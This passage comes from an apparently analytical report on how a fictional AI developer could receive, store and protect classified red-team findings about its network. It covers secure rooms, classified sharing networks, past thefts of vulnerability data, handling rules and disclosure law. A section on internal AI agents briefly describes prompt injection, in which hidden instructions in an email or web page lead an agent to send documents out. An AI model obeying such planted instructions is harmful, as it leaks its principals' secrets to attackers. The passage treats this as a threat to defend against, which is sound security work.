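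An earlier version of the specifications, reproduced by the shielding company Signals Defense in *ICD 705* (2013), called for builders to avoid windows where possible, especially on the ground floor. Any remaining windows had to stay permanently shut, and some needed alarms. A developer with a glass-walled office would probably have to build an enclosed room inside it.

When the work is finished, the accrediting official checks the room against the approved plans and accredits it in writing. If the room later loses its accreditation, ODNI's *ICS 705-2* lets officials re-accredit it once under its original standards, as long as the company has controlled it at the Secret level for less than a year in the meantime. That could help Wexcombe if the NSA stopped sponsoring the room after one test and came back ten months later for another.

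### Rules inside the room

People leave their phones, smartwatches and other personal electronics outside a SCIF. Visitors sign a log, and cleared staff escort anyone who lacks the right access. A note about a classified document is itself classified, so the reader marks it, locks it up and leaves it there.

Some people with disabilities can't leave their devices outside a secure room, and GAO concluded that further guidance would help them get the devices they need in SCIFs. An engineer whose hearing aid connects by Bluetooth might need permission to wear it, and Wexcombe should request that permission well before the engineer is due to read anything classified.

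### Cost and time

No US agency seems to publish what a contractor's SCIF costs to build or run, or the average time to accreditation. In May 2026 the consultancy Plante Moran wrote in *Why classified space is now essential for federal contractors* that companies invest "millions" before they know whether they have won the work, and that the process from construction to accreditation can take several years. Adamo Security reports that even the smallest projects rarely finish in under six months. Both firms sell advice or construction to companies that want SCIFs, so these are trade estimates, and neither describes a typical room.

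The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2025) gave the intelligence agencies 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to estimate what it would cost the government to bring their SCIFs into line with Directive 705. The estimates go to congressional committees and don't have to cover rooms that companies pay for. The law also ordered a plan for a system that would track accreditation and let cleared companies follow their own applications.

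Running costs are even harder to estimate. The alarm needs monitoring around the clock, and somebody has to control the keys, the log and the papers. ODNI's 2020 report cited "prohibitive costs" for a government SCIF that several users would need only occasionally. Wexcombe would use its room in much the same way.

A rough calculation shows how hard it would be for Wexcombe to justify a SCIF. Suppose the room costs $2 million and the alternative is to fly three engineers to Maryland. If each spends $1,500 on travel and loses two eight-hour working days at $150 an hour, the trip costs $11,700. Wexcombe could make about 170 such trips for the price of the room, excluding running costs. These numbers are guesses, but they would have to be very different to justify a SCIF for a developer that expects one test a year. A developer with regular classified work might be able to justify one.

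### Using somebody else's room

The simplest alternative is for the engineers to read the finding at an NSA site, or at an FBI field office, as bank executives did in 2013. A field office near Wexcombe would save them the flight, if the FBI agrees and the NSA is willing to send the document there. They would still need an appointment each time they wanted to check a detail.

Wexcombe could also share a SCIF that another company already runs. Under a co-use agreement, the host and the tenant sign a memorandum, and the tenant accepts the limits on the host's accreditation and pays for any changes it needs. ODNI reports that organisations have done this "thousands of times". Some rooms are approved for reading but not for discussion, so they would be little use to two engineers who have to agree on a repair.

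The NSA would have to find a host for Wexcombe, because ODNI's database of SCIFs, which lists their locations, sponsors and co-use agreements, is open only to government accreditors and security specialists. The most likely hosts are defence contractors and cloud companies. Some of these sell AI models themselves, and Wexcombe might not want a competitor to know how often its security engineers come to read classified findings.

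Commercial shared rooms are the newest option. Plante Moran describes a "WeWork for SCIFs", in which companies rent time in underused federal rooms or private suites. ODNI rejected a similar idea in 2020 because it thought that neutral SCIFs would cost too much and conflict with rules on purchasing, office space and the protection of information, and that co-use already met the need. Companies that rent space still need a sponsor, since ODNI requires one for shared SCIFs too.

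A House bill, H.R. 6326, would give the Defense Department 180 days to produce a plan for speeding up commercial SCIFs, according to the summary on Congress Docket. The plan would include standard building templates, a review of mobile classified terminals, and a proposal to make shared commercial facilities valid workplaces for all types of classified work the department authorises. The last item suggests that they aren't always valid now. The bill would require the plan but not its adoption.

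| Option | What Wexcombe needs | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Its own safe | A facility clearance with approval for storage | Can't hold compartmented information |
| Its own SCIF | A sponsor, an approved design and accreditation | Probably millions of dollars and a long wait |
| A prefabricated SCIF, delivered like a site trailer | The same approvals, a concrete pad and power | Quicker to install, but still needs accreditation |
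| An agency or field office | An invitation | An appointment for every question |
| Another contractor's SCIF | An agreement with the host, and government approval | The host's limits, and perhaps its curiosity |
| A commercial suite | A sponsor and rent | Some agencies may not accept it |

### A classified network for companies

A network can deliver classified reports to a company's own site, so nobody has to carry paper. The Defense Department built one, DIBNet-S, for its contractors. It belongs to a cybersecurity programme that began in 2008 and had more than 1,200 industry partners by 2026, according to ExecutiveGov. The department's cyber crime centre, DC3, runs the programme's sharing hub, which handles both unclassified and classified threat information. Only cleared contractors could join the programme until April 2024, when the department admitted others that hold its sensitive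 unclassified data. The newcomers presumably can't see the classified information.

In a 2018 Council on Foreign Relations paper, *Sharing Classified Cyber Threat Information With the Private Sector*, Robert Knake proposed that DHS build a similar network for banks, electricity suppliers and other critical companies. Knake, who had directed cyber policy on President Obama's National Security Council, argued that these companies can't defend themselves against foreign states without government help, and that the existing ways of giving it were too slow or too opaque. For example, customers of DHS's secret blocking service couldn't tell what the provider had blocked or why.

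Knake was frank about the obstacles:

- Many more people would need clearances, which raises the risk of leaks and lengthens the queue.
- Foreign investors own many critical companies, and many chief executives refuse background checks.
- DHS would have to pay for each clearance it granted to a company employee.
- Intelligence agencies may feel that warning companies isn't their job, and would have to drop other work to do it.
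- Spying to help companies could weaken the US position that states shouldn't steal secrets for commercial gain.

His remedies included letting DHS keep fees from companies, reusing companies' own background checks, and dropping any requirement that chief executives or directors hold clearances or US citizenship. Dropping that requirement would have stopped a reluctant chief executive from blocking Wexcombe's clearance. The objections about intelligence priorities matter less for a red-team finding, because the NSA already has the information.

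Knake gave no measurements of how much the contractors' network had improved security. In an earlier article for the Council on Foreign Relations, he called the programme highly effective but said its main value was collaboration among the members, rather than the government's secrets. If he was right, AI developers could get some of the benefit by sharing unclassified information. But he also thought that secure devices and cleared users helped the collaboration work, and competitors may need that kind of reassurance before they admit to a break-in. Knake acknowledged in *Could the Private Sector Build Its Own Classified Information Sharing Network?* that companies couldn't set up a classified version alone.

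A Senate bill proposes something closer to what Wexcombe needs. Section 701 of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would have the NSA's AI Security Center run a three-year pilot that shares intelligence with AI developers. The centre would write rules for storing and handling the intelligence and use tearlines where it could. It might also set up a dedicated sharing system. In August 2026 the committee recommended that the Senate pass the bill.

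Wexcombe wouldn't qualify, because the pilot covers only developers that serve the Defense Department or an intelligence agency. The text also defines a participant as a person who "is a United States citizen", a requirement that doesn't fit a company. Participants could use the intelligence only against malicious foreign activity, so a vulnerability that only friendly testers have found may fall outside the scheme.

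A developer with access to a classified network could avoid travelling and easily send follow-up questions, but it would still need an approved room for the terminal.

### What AI developers are known to have

No public account seems to describe a SCIF at an AI developer's own offices in 2025 or 2026. A company has little reason to advertise a SCIF, so one may still exist.

A contract for classified work doesn't show that a company has a secure room at its own site, because its models can run in somebody else's facilities. Claude was one of the few language models approved for the Defense Department's classified networks, but Fortune (2026) reports that this depended on a 2024 deal with Palantir and Amazon Web Services, which provided the secure infrastructure. OpenAI agreed in February 2026 to put its models on the department's classified network. *OpenAI strikes deal with US Department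 of War* (Padmanabhan, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it would operate "on cloud networks only" and send engineers to support the work. Those engineers could work in government or contractor rooms.

In May 2026 the department announced a wider group of firms whose AI would run on networks for Secret and more highly classified information. Breaking Defense noted that Anthropic wasn't among them. The listed firms probably have the easiest route to a SCIF, since they have a government customer that can sponsor one and partners that may already have one to share. A developer outside the group, or one in a dispute with the administration, would have to rely on the NSA's goodwill.

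### Reading in one building and repairing in another

An engineer can't take a connected laptop into a SCIF, so she can't look at the server while she reads about its flaw. An on-site SCIF shortens the trip, but she still has to remember what she read, go back to her desk and make the change.

The remote-access flaw would be hard for anyone to remember correctly, since two of the product's settings may have nearly identical names and opposite effects. She can't safely write a reminder, because the link between the setting and the flaw is classified. If she picks the wrong setting, the server will probably keep working normally, and nobody will notice the mistake until the NSA checks the settings in its laboratory.

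The NSA can spare her most of the memorizing by sending Wexcombe a complete recommended settings file through ordinary channels. The file would cover every setting without marking the one the finding concerns. She and the second engineer would install it, then read the finding to learn which line must never change. They would have one fact to remember instead of a procedure, and each could catch the other's mistakes.

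Later, a server may fail at night, and an on-call engineer may want to restore the old settings. He can't know why that is dangerous, so Wexcombe needs a rule that nobody changes the locked file until a cleared engineer approves. When the maker renames half the settings in an update, the cleared engineers will have to reread the finding before they approve anything. They can do that in ten minutes if the finding is in a safe at Wexcombe. If it is in Maryland, they will have to delay the update until someone can fly there, or guess which of the new settings are safe.

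## Keeping the findings from being stolen

A Secret finding locked in an approved safe is hard to steal, but most of what Wexcombe's engineers work from is unclassified. Unless the company plans otherwise, they will keep it on the same network that the testers broke into. An intruder who copies it before the engineers have finished the fixes will learn which weaknesses the testers found without having to search for them.

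### Why a thief would want the list

An intruder in a large network usually has to find out which accounts matter, where the valuable files are and whether anybody is watching. With Wexcombe's findings, an intruder would already know of an account that can probably open the weights, the script that contains its password, and a way to send files out without setting off an alarm.

Somebody still has to turn a description into a working attack, but AI models have made that cheaper. Hacktron's company page, *Über uns*, reports that Claude Opus built a working attack on the copy of Google's Chrome browser inside the chat program Discord for about $2,283 in usage fees. In a three-model comparison listed in Hacktron's *In the news*, only GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra completed a similar task, starting from published security patches, for about $1,597. Hacktron is a security start-up that sells AI bug-hunting,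 so it has reason to publicise its successes. Even so, a finding that identifies the machine, the fault and the way to check it gives an attacker a better starting point than a patch does.

The test leaves at least two versions of the findings. Wexcombe holds the unclassified one. The NSA holds the full account, which includes the route, the tool and the foreign group's habits. The NSA also holds drafts of the unclassified text, which may be on ordinary office systems. A thief would gain more from the NSA's material, and Wexcombe can't inspect how the agency stores it.

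The government's record of protecting sensitive information is mixed. The NSA lost the hacking tool behind WannaCry to thieves. DOJ OIG's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Information Security Management Program* (2026) found weaknesses in four of the ten areas it examined, along with vulnerabilities remaining from three recommendations in earlier audits. The inspector general published only a summary because the law requires care with information that could harm security if disclosed, so readers can't tell whether the weak systems hold information about companies.

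### What thieves have taken

Five cases involve stores of vulnerability information much like a red-team report. The table separates confirmed thefts from cases where the evidence is thinner.

| Case | What the intruder reached | For how long | How certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2013 | A database of unfixed flaws in Windows and other products | Microsoft probably fixed the flaws within months | Five former employees described it, and Microsoft declined to discuss it |
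| Mozilla, 2015 | 185 private reports, 10 of them on severe flaws not yet fixed | Up to 335 days between the theft of a report and the repair | Confirmed |
| HackerOne, 2022 | Reports of flaws in customers' systems | 4 April to 23 June | Confirmed by the company |
| CISA, 2024 | Possibly chemical plants' vulnerability assessments and security plans | 23 to 26 January | Possible access, with no evidence of copying |
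| F5, 2025 | Source code and notes on undisclosed flaws | "Long-term" access that began on an unknown date | Confirmed |

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, gave the fullest account of such a theft in *Improving Security for Bugzilla* (2015). The attacker got into the bug tracker with the password of a privileged user, who had apparently used it on another website that was later breached. The tracker's logs recorded which reports the attacker opened and when. Of the 53 reports on severe flaws, 43 described flaws that the released version of Firefox had already fixed, so they were probably useless for attacks. Somebody used one of the other ten flaws to collect private data from Firefox users who visited a Russian news site.

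In Reuters' *Microsoft responded quietly after detecting secret database hack* (2017), five former Microsoft employees said that little more than a password protected the database of security flaws. Microsoft compared the stolen flaws with later attacks on other organisations and concluded that those attackers could have got their information elsewhere. Three of the five thought Microsoft's study had too little data to support that conclusion. It relied partly on automatic crash reports, and skilled attacks seldom cause crashes.

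F5 sells equipment that manages traffic into large organisations' networks, including federal ones. According to its *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing to investors, F5 learned of the intrusion on 9 August and disclosed it on 15 October, 67 days later. The Justice Department had decided in September that a delay was warranted. F5 said it knew of no undisclosed critical flaws and no attacks using the stolen notes. CISA, however, called the intruder "an imminent threat to federal networks" in an emergency directive quoted by FedRAMP (2025), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Hackers Blamed for Severe Breach at US Cyber Firm F5* (2025) reported that people familiar with the matter blamed hackers backed by the Chinese state.

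CISA added a flaw in F5's main product line to its list of exploited flaws in March 2026, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-53521*. The listing doesn't show that the attackers learned of the flaw from the stolen files.

HackerOne runs a platform where outside hackers report flaws to companies for rewards. One of its own employees read customers' reports and submitted some of them again to claim the money. The employee didn't have to break in, since The Stack (2022) quotes HackerOne's founder as saying that the access was "central to the individual's daily job responsibilities". A customer complained about a suspicious duplicate, and HackerOne identified the likely culprit within 11 hours. Without the complaint, the thefts might have gone on much longer. A Twitter account with the same handle as the suspect called the company's claims baseless.

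#### The case where nobody can be sure

The intrusion at CISA is the closest match to the case of a government agency holding information about companies' weaknesses. High-risk chemical plants had to send CISA assessments of their vulnerabilities and plans for dealing with them. CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification* explains that an intruder planted a program on a remote-access device in front of the system. The program could be used to run commands, and the intruder returned to it several times over two days. CISA found no sign that the intruder got past the device or copied any data. CISA had encrypted the files and kept the keys out of the intruder's reach.

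CISA still told every affected participant that someone might have read their files. Its letter, CISA (2024), is dated 20 June, almost five months after the agency detected the intrusion. Recorded Future News had already reported the attack in March, according to The Record's *CISA confirms hackers may have accessed data from chemical facilities*. A chemical plant that had described a weak fence in its assessment went all that time without knowing it might need to fix the fence urgently.

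Wexcombe should therefore ask that its agreement with the NSA require the agency to warn it within, say, 72 hours if anyone may have reached a system holding its findings, even if no theft is confirmed. Mozilla's experience suggests that Wexcombe should also log every time someone opens a finding in its own copy, so that after a break-in it can tell which ones the intruder read and fix those first.

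#### Cases from 2026

No theft of a company's red-team findings seems to have become public in 2026, but that is weak evidence that none occurred, since Microsoft's case took four years to become public. Two other incidents are relevant to how to store findings.

On 8 August, attackers broke into a server at JetBrains, a software company, through a known flaw. Wiz, a cloud security firm, reports that JetBrains had intended to patch the server but it remained vulnerable. JetBrains noticed the break-in on 23 August. The attackers also found a backup from 2024 containing passwords and keys that opened other files.

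Hacktron's researchers got into the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of OpenAI employees, apparently also in 2026. They say they did it in less than 72 hours by linking two bugs, and demonstrated their access with a harmless code change. The Wall Street Journal item on Hacktron's press page describes them as reaching OpenAI's internal code system. The researchers meant no harm, and nothing suggests they were after security findings, but they could have accessed any finding an engineer had pasted into one of those accounts.

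### Which findings to guard hardest

Suppose Wexcombe has 20 findings after a year in which both the NSA and commercial testers attacked its network. Its engineers fix ten in 30 days, six in 90 days and four in 365 days. A finding-day is one finding left open for one day.

| Group | Findings | Days open | Finding-days | Share (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 10 | 30 | 300 | 13% |
| Medium | 6 | 90 | 540 | 23% |
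| Slow | 4 | 365 | 1,460 | 63% |
| Total | 20 | | 2,300 | |

A thief who copied the list on a random day of the year would get about six open findings on average (2,300 ÷ 365), always including the four slow ones.

That understates the problem, because the thief can keep using a finding until someone fixes the flaw. If the theft happens on day 60, the ten quick findings are already worthless. The six medium ones have 30 days left each, or 180 in total, and the four slow ones have 305 each, or 1,220, which is 87% of all the remaining days. Averaged over every possible day of theft, the slow findings' share is about 90%.

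Mozilla's exposure also came mostly from a few flaws. Three of its ten dangerous flaws stayed open for 131, 157 and 335 days after the attacker read about them, a total of 623 days. The other seven added at most 194 days, so those three made up at least three-quarters of the exposure.

But the flaw that somebody used against Firefox users was one of those open for less than 36 days. Repair time is a poor guide if one finding is much more useful than the rest. Wexcombe should therefore put the tightest restrictions on findings that are slow to repair and on any that lead straight to the weights, such as the service account, however quick the repair. Repairing the other quick findings this week does more good than building an elaborate way to hide them.

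The calculation also helps the company decide where to assign engineers. Cutting the slow repairs from 365 days to 180 would save 740 finding-days, almost a third of the total. Repairing all ten quick findings instantly would save only 300. If a slow repair can't be sped up because it needs a new product or a manufacturer's patch, a temporary barrier also saves finding-days.

The remote-access flaw will almost certainly take a long time to fix. Its details stay on classified systems, but Wexcombe's unclassified list of actions for the three internet-facing servers contains clues to it, so the list will need protecting until the flaw is fixed.

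### Rules for the company's copy

Wexcombe can write most of its handling rules itself, though a marking such as Controlled Unclassified Information would make some of them compulsory. Each rule has a drawback, usually the time it takes.

The company should keep a short list of named readers and give each one only the findings they will fix. After the theft, Mozilla cut the number of people with privileged access and limited what each could do. If a reader sees three findings out of 20, one dishonest reader or stolen password exposes only those three. But the repair team may not notice when two findings have the same cause, so the head of security, or somebody else with all the findings, has to check for that.

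The findings also need their own system, with a login separate from the one used for everything else at Wexcombe. Testers who take over an ordinary network can usually read whatever its administrators can, and so could an intruder. Former Microsoft employees said the company separated its database from the corporate network after the breach and required two proofs of identity. CISA's encryption would be worth copying too. But a separate system is one more machine to patch and back up, and if opening it takes ten minutes, engineers will start copying text to their laptops.

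Numbered copies help trace a theft but don't prevent it. Each reader's copy carries a different number, and perhaps small differences in wording, so a leaked page points to one person. This might have made HackerOne's investigation easier. It also makes honest readers more careful about forwarding pages. However, someone has to keep a register of the copies, and the method fails if a thief paraphrases the findings.

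#### Splitting the route from the names

Wexcombe can store the description of an attack separately from the names of the accounts and storage areas involved. One document describes how an account's password in a script led to a sensitive file, calling the account A7 and the storage area B2. A second document, kept on another system, identifies A7 and B2. Someone who stole only the first would learn that a weakness exists but not where, and the second alone would reveal only that svc-evalsync is of interest.

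Splitting a finding across two documents means the engineer needs both and may match a code to the wrong machine. It also does little to protect unusual systems. Wexcombe has only one backup channel, so a description of the channel identifies it whatever its code. Splitting is probably worth it for the four slow findings, where the engineer consults the documents a few times over a year, but not for a password that somebody can change the same day.

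#### Findings in the ticket queue

Companies normally track repairs in a ticketing program, and engineers, contractors and other programs can often read every ticket. BeyondMachines' *European Space Agency reports breach of external engineering servers* describes how a thief posted screenshots of the agency's ticketing system to prove a break-in. The agency has confirmed that hackers broke into servers outside its main network, but the thief's claim to have taken more than 200 gigabytes is unconfirmed.

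Some companies put security flaws in their ordinary tickets. Atlassian, which makes the ticketing program Jira, uses its own internal Jira to track flaws that outside researchers report, and fixes them by set deadlines. A company that moves its findings somewhere else loses the ticket system's deadlines, and an engineer who works from the ticket queue may forget a task that isn't in it.

A blank ticket, which has a number, a due date and the instruction to open the findings system but doesn't name the machine or the fault, solves much of this. Its title should look like that of any other maintenance task, since a thief who sees 20 tickets called "restricted" knows how many weaknesses to look for.

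#### Deleting after the retest

Wexcombe should delete the route, the evidence and the screenshots once a retest confirms the repair. A repaired finding is less dangerous than an open one, but it still shows how the network fits together and which mistakes the company's engineers tend to make. Deleting a finding too early is worse than keeping it too long. JetBrains had meant to patch its server, and a company that deletes a finding when the ticket is closed, before anyone has checked the repair, loses its record of a hole that may still be there.

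Deleting the findings protects them only if the copies in backups are deleted too, as the stolen 2024 backup shows. This takes extra work because most backup systems are designed to prevent files from being lost. Deletion also removes the history a company would need if an update undid the repair two years later. Wexcombe could keep one line per finding, recording the setting that must not change and the date of the retest, and delete the rest. Its lawyers may have to approve each deletion, because a lawsuit can require a company to keep documents.

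When a flaw is in a product that other companies use, the details should stay secret for some time after it is fixed. GitLab, which hosts software code, waits 90 days after releasing a patch before it publishes details, according to its *HackerOne Process*.

### Internal AI agents

Many companies now let AI agents search internal documents, summarise meetings and write code. At AI developers, agents do a growing share of the programming, and Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) notes that they work with light human oversight and have access to production systems and research pipelines. An agent with that much access can read the findings too, but companies usually leave it off the list of who has access.

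Findings could escape this way by several routes:

- An assistant that can read every shared drive answers a question from an employee who can't. Somebody asks why the login server is changing, and the answer includes the finding.
- An outsider hides instructions in an email or a web page that the agent reads, and the agent follows them and sends the document out.
- The agent's own logs and saved conversations hold the text long after the engineer has deleted the original.
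- Somebody breaks into an employee's account with the agent, as Hacktron's researchers did at OpenAI.

Meeting tools create the same problem even when no agent acts wrongly. When Cathedral broke into Anthropic, it gained access to meeting transcripts, which could have included one of a call about a repair.

Wexcombe should store the findings where no agent has an account and none of its search tools index them, and switch off transcription when people discuss them. The head of security can easily test the storage by writing a fake finding about a server that doesn't exist, storing it with the real ones, and asking each assistant about that server once a month. If an answer includes details from the fake finding, some system is reading the store.

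The ban is a real drawback if Wexcombe's engineers are used to having an agent write most of their changes. They can still use one for some of the work. For example, an engineer can ask an agent for a script that limits an account to one folder, without naming the account or mentioning that testers abused it, and then fill in the name by hand. This becomes tedious for a repair that takes a week of programming, and an agent running on an isolated machine with no internet connection would work better.

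### Does secrecy delay the repair?

The strictest critics of these rules argue, with good reason, that secrecy doesn't stop people from discovering an open weakness on their own. Every rule that makes a finding harder to reach also makes the weakness harder to fix. Defense Department auditors found weaknesses that stayed open because the people responsible for them had never heard of the findings.

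Suppose, using the invented figures, that the full set of rules delays the repair of each of the 20 findings by 14 days while readers get accounts and engineers look up codes. That adds 280 finding-days, raising the total from 2,300 to 2,580. The rules would then have to cut the chance of a theft by about 11% just to keep a thief's expected number of open findings the same. Isolating a database that only a password had protected would probably cut the chance by much more than that, but numbering copies might not be enough on its own.

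The strict rules don't hinder an attacker who finds a weakness without the list, and the 280 extra finding-days of delay help that attacker. If Wexcombe applied the rules only to the four slow findings and the service account, the same delay would add 70 finding-days, about 3%. The slow repairs might not be delayed even that much, since an engineer waiting eight months for a new product can spare two weeks for paperwork at the start.

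A group can also keep flaws secret and still fix them quickly if it is large enough to do the work. The Athena coalition, which the security firm Chainguard set up in 2026, shares unpublished flaws in free software among more than two dozen companies and repairs them before anyone announces them. Help Net Security reports 2,000 patches across 500 projects, so an embargo doesn't prevent fast work. It may still slow the work, since nobody has published how long those repairs would have taken in the open.

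By keeping quiet until October, F5 could publish its updates on the day it announced the theft, and customers downloaded the new versions 24,000 times within a week, according to its *Lessons we are learning from our security incident* (2025). But until then, those customers were running equipment whose weaknesses a foreign state had read about, and they had no reason to act quickly. Had they known, they could at least have taken the equipment's control pages off the internet, which F5 recommends anyway.

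Wexcombe's engineers are in a better position than F5's customers because somebody at their company always knows about a restricted finding. The danger is that work on the finding stalls and no one outside the small group notices. A deadline can address this. If a restricted finding is more than 14 days overdue, the head of security must either add another engineer to the list of readers or explain the delay to the board in writing.

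## Who owns the findings and who else can obtain them

A customer's lawyer or a regulator may ask for any copy of the findings, including a memo in which Wexcombe's head of security explains an overdue repair to the board. Whether they get it depends mostly on who wrote that copy, who holds it, and how the holder got it.

### The government's claim to the report

US copyright law doesn't protect what federal employees write as part of their jobs, so nobody holds a US copyright on a report written by NSA staff. If a contractor does the testing, the contractor may hold a copyright. The government claims control over who sees classified findings.

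That claim applies to Wexcombe's cleared staff through Standard Form 312 (SF-312), the agreement people sign before they receive classified information. In clause 7 of ODNI's *Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement* (2013), the signer accepts that all such information is "the property of, or under the control of" the government until an authorised official or a court decides otherwise. Signers must return classified material on demand and when the job that required it ends. They also sign over to the government any money they make from an unauthorised disclosure.

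The clause doesn't settle who owns a fact about Wexcombe's server, because the signer agrees only that the government owns or controls the information. It binds only the individuals who sign it, not Wexcombe or its uncleared engineers. Wexcombe still owns its logs, settings and notes.

Signers can't negotiate the form. ISOO's *Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement (Standard Form 312) Briefing Booklet*, which explains an older edition, states that an agency may not accept a copy the signer has altered. A signer is liable only if they knew, or reasonably should have known, that the information was classified and that their action could disclose it. SF-312 doesn't require signers to submit writing for review before publication, but the separate form for compartmented intelligence does. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take the earnings from a book by Frank Snepp, a former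 CIA officer, because he published it without the review he had promised. The government didn't claim that the book contained secrets. If the NSA puts the remote-access flaw in a compartment, the engineers who read about it should expect to submit their conference talks on related subjects for review.

Even when findings are unclassified, the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose a company's confidential business information without legal authority, so the NSA can't freely give Wexcombe's settings to a rival. The agency could still tell other developers that service accounts often have too many privileges.

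### When an engineer finds the flaw herself

Suppose an uncleared engineer at Wexcombe finds the remote-access flaw on her own three months after the test. She has signed nothing, and the government can't classify her discovery because it neither produced nor controls what she found. Wexcombe may fix the flaw, report it to the product's maker and publish it, even though that would end the NSA's use of the flaw.

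There are narrow exceptions. Data on the design of nuclear weapons counts as secret whoever produces it, and in 1979 the government used that rule to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb. It dropped the case after other people published similar material. The government can also impose secrecy on a private patent application, so a company that tries to patent its repair risks being barred from discussing it.

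Her legal position would be much weaker if she published that the NSA had used the flaw. A criminal statute, which ISOO's booklet reproduces, applies to anyone who knowingly discloses communications intelligence secrets, whether or not they signed a form. A prosecutor would have to show that she knew the information was classified.

Her briefed colleagues can't confirm her discovery. According to ISOO, information stays classified after a newspaper publishes it, and a signer who confirms the story makes a further unauthorised disclosure. The engineer who has read the Secret finding can't tell her to drop it either, because that would be a hint. Wexcombe should therefore send all reports of new flaws to somebody who hasn't been briefed and who handles every report the same way.

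The company may later have to prove that it made the discovery independently. An old agreement between industry and the Defense Security Service, the predecessor of the agency that now oversees cleared companies, offers useful wording. DSS's *Partnership Agreement* excused government staff from liability over a company's information if they could show that they already knew it, or that people without direct or indirect access to it had developed it. Wexcombe could ask for the same exceptions in its own favour and collect the evidence as follows:

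- Before the test, a commercial firm attacks the network, and Wexcombe seals the results. It gives the NSA only a hash, a short code calculated from the file that would change if anybody edited it. The hash proves later what Wexcombe knew, without telling the testers where to look.
- Whoever finds a flaw afterwards writes a dated note of what they were doing, which tool they used and why they were looking there.
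- The head of security keeps a list of who has received classified findings, and when.

"Indirect" access is the difficult part. The strange login record of 9 November belongs to Wexcombe, but if the engineer started from it, she was looking there only because the NSA had attacked. A program that sends malformed data to every internet-facing server each month would be a much better starting point, because it would have tested that server whether or not the NSA had attacked.

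### Who can demand a copy

Anyone, including Wexcombe's competitors, may request a federal agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), although intelligence agencies can't fulfill requests from foreign governments. The act doesn't cover Wexcombe's own files. The NSA can withhold properly classified information, and a 1959 law lets it withhold even unclassified information about its activities.

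A copy at another agency is more exposed to disclosure. FOIA exempts confidential commercial information "obtained from" a person or company, but courts have generally not extended that to analysis that officials produce themselves. The settings that testers read from Wexcombe's server are therefore more likely to be exempt than the testers' opinion of them. Agencies withheld security-sensitive papers under an exemption for internal personnel matters until the Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that it didn't cover Navy maps of stored explosives. Marking a document as Controlled Unclassified Information doesn't exempt it either. A 1987 executive order generally requires agencies to warn a company before they release information the company has marked as confidential, which gives the company time to object or sue.

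Three other laws can help, and the table compares them with FOIA's own exemptions.

| Protection | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| FOIA exemptions | Classified findings, NSA activities, and commercial information from the company | Some unclassified analysis by officials at other agencies |
| Protected Critical Infrastructure Information | What Wexcombe voluntarily submits to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) | What the NSA finds, and Wexcombe's own copy |
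| Cooperative research agreement | Commercially sensitive results of joint research, for up to five years | Results of a test that doesn't count as research |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Threat indicators and defensive measures that Wexcombe shares | What the NSA finds, and Wexcombe's own copy |

The infrastructure programme bars officials and outsiders from using a company's submission directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's written consent. If Wexcombe wrote its own account of each finding and submitted it, a plaintiff could still ask Wexcombe for the original.

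In principle, a cooperative research agreement is the best fit because it lets an agency protect sensitive results as if the company had supplied them, even when the agency's own staff produced them. But a routine break-in test may not count as research. An agreement to study how to defend stored model weights, with the test as one experiment, would have a stronger claim to being research.

### The 2015 act in December 2026

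The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act covers voluntary sharing between companies and federal agencies, and its definition of a threat indicator includes a security vulnerability. The act probably applies if Wexcombe describes svc-evalsync to the government for a defensive purpose. According to Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025), the act exempts shared information from public-records laws, preserves legal privilege and trade-secret protection, and limits agencies to cybersecurity uses. The act also lets officials use shared information against some crimes, including espionage and trade-secret theft.

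A company's protection against lawsuits is less certain if it deals directly with the NSA. Protection for reports to the government generally depends on using a channel run by DHS, and Congress barred the president from moving that channel to the NSA.

The act was still in force in early December 2026 but was due to expire on 11 December. Its original ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it that November, let it lapse again at the end of January 2026, and renewed it days later. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) describes that renewal as retroactive, and Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* (2026) notes that it changed only the end date. A stopgap spending law then extended the act into December.

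The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the act through 2035 (MeriTalk, *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, 2026). In July the Senate fell short of the votes it needed to begin debate on its own version. Negotiators were considering attaching the defence bill to the next stopgap funding bill (Jewish Insider, *So much to do, so little time*, 2026). On 3 December The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026) still listed the defence bill as unfinished.

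Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the act, insists that any long renewal include a free-speech provision, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). He will lose the chair when Democrats take over the Senate in January. Another stopgap seemed likely, and the White House suggested one lasting until 31 March, but it would extend the act only if Congress included an extension in the text.

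Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) quotes business groups that warned in July that a lapse would endanger Gold Eagle, the Treasury's new clearinghouse for finding and patching vulnerabilities. A lapse would affect Wexcombe less. Information that a company shares before the act expires stays protected afterwards, so Wexcombe should send whatever it plans to share while the act is in force.

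### What the company has to disclose

A test that Wexcombe invited isn't a breach, and several disclosure rules depend on that distinction. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) defines a cybersecurity incident as "an unauthorized occurrence" on or through a company's systems, as quoted in SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), a letter from bank trade groups. The coming federal rule for critical infrastructure covers only events that happen "without lawful authority", according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). It would give companies 72 hours to report a substantial incident and will probably take effect in early 2027.

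Copying the dummy weights file therefore triggers neither rule. But testers who enter a cloud provider's systems without permission have gone beyond what Wexcombe could authorise. If testers find a real intruder, the ordinary duties apply in full.

#### Investors

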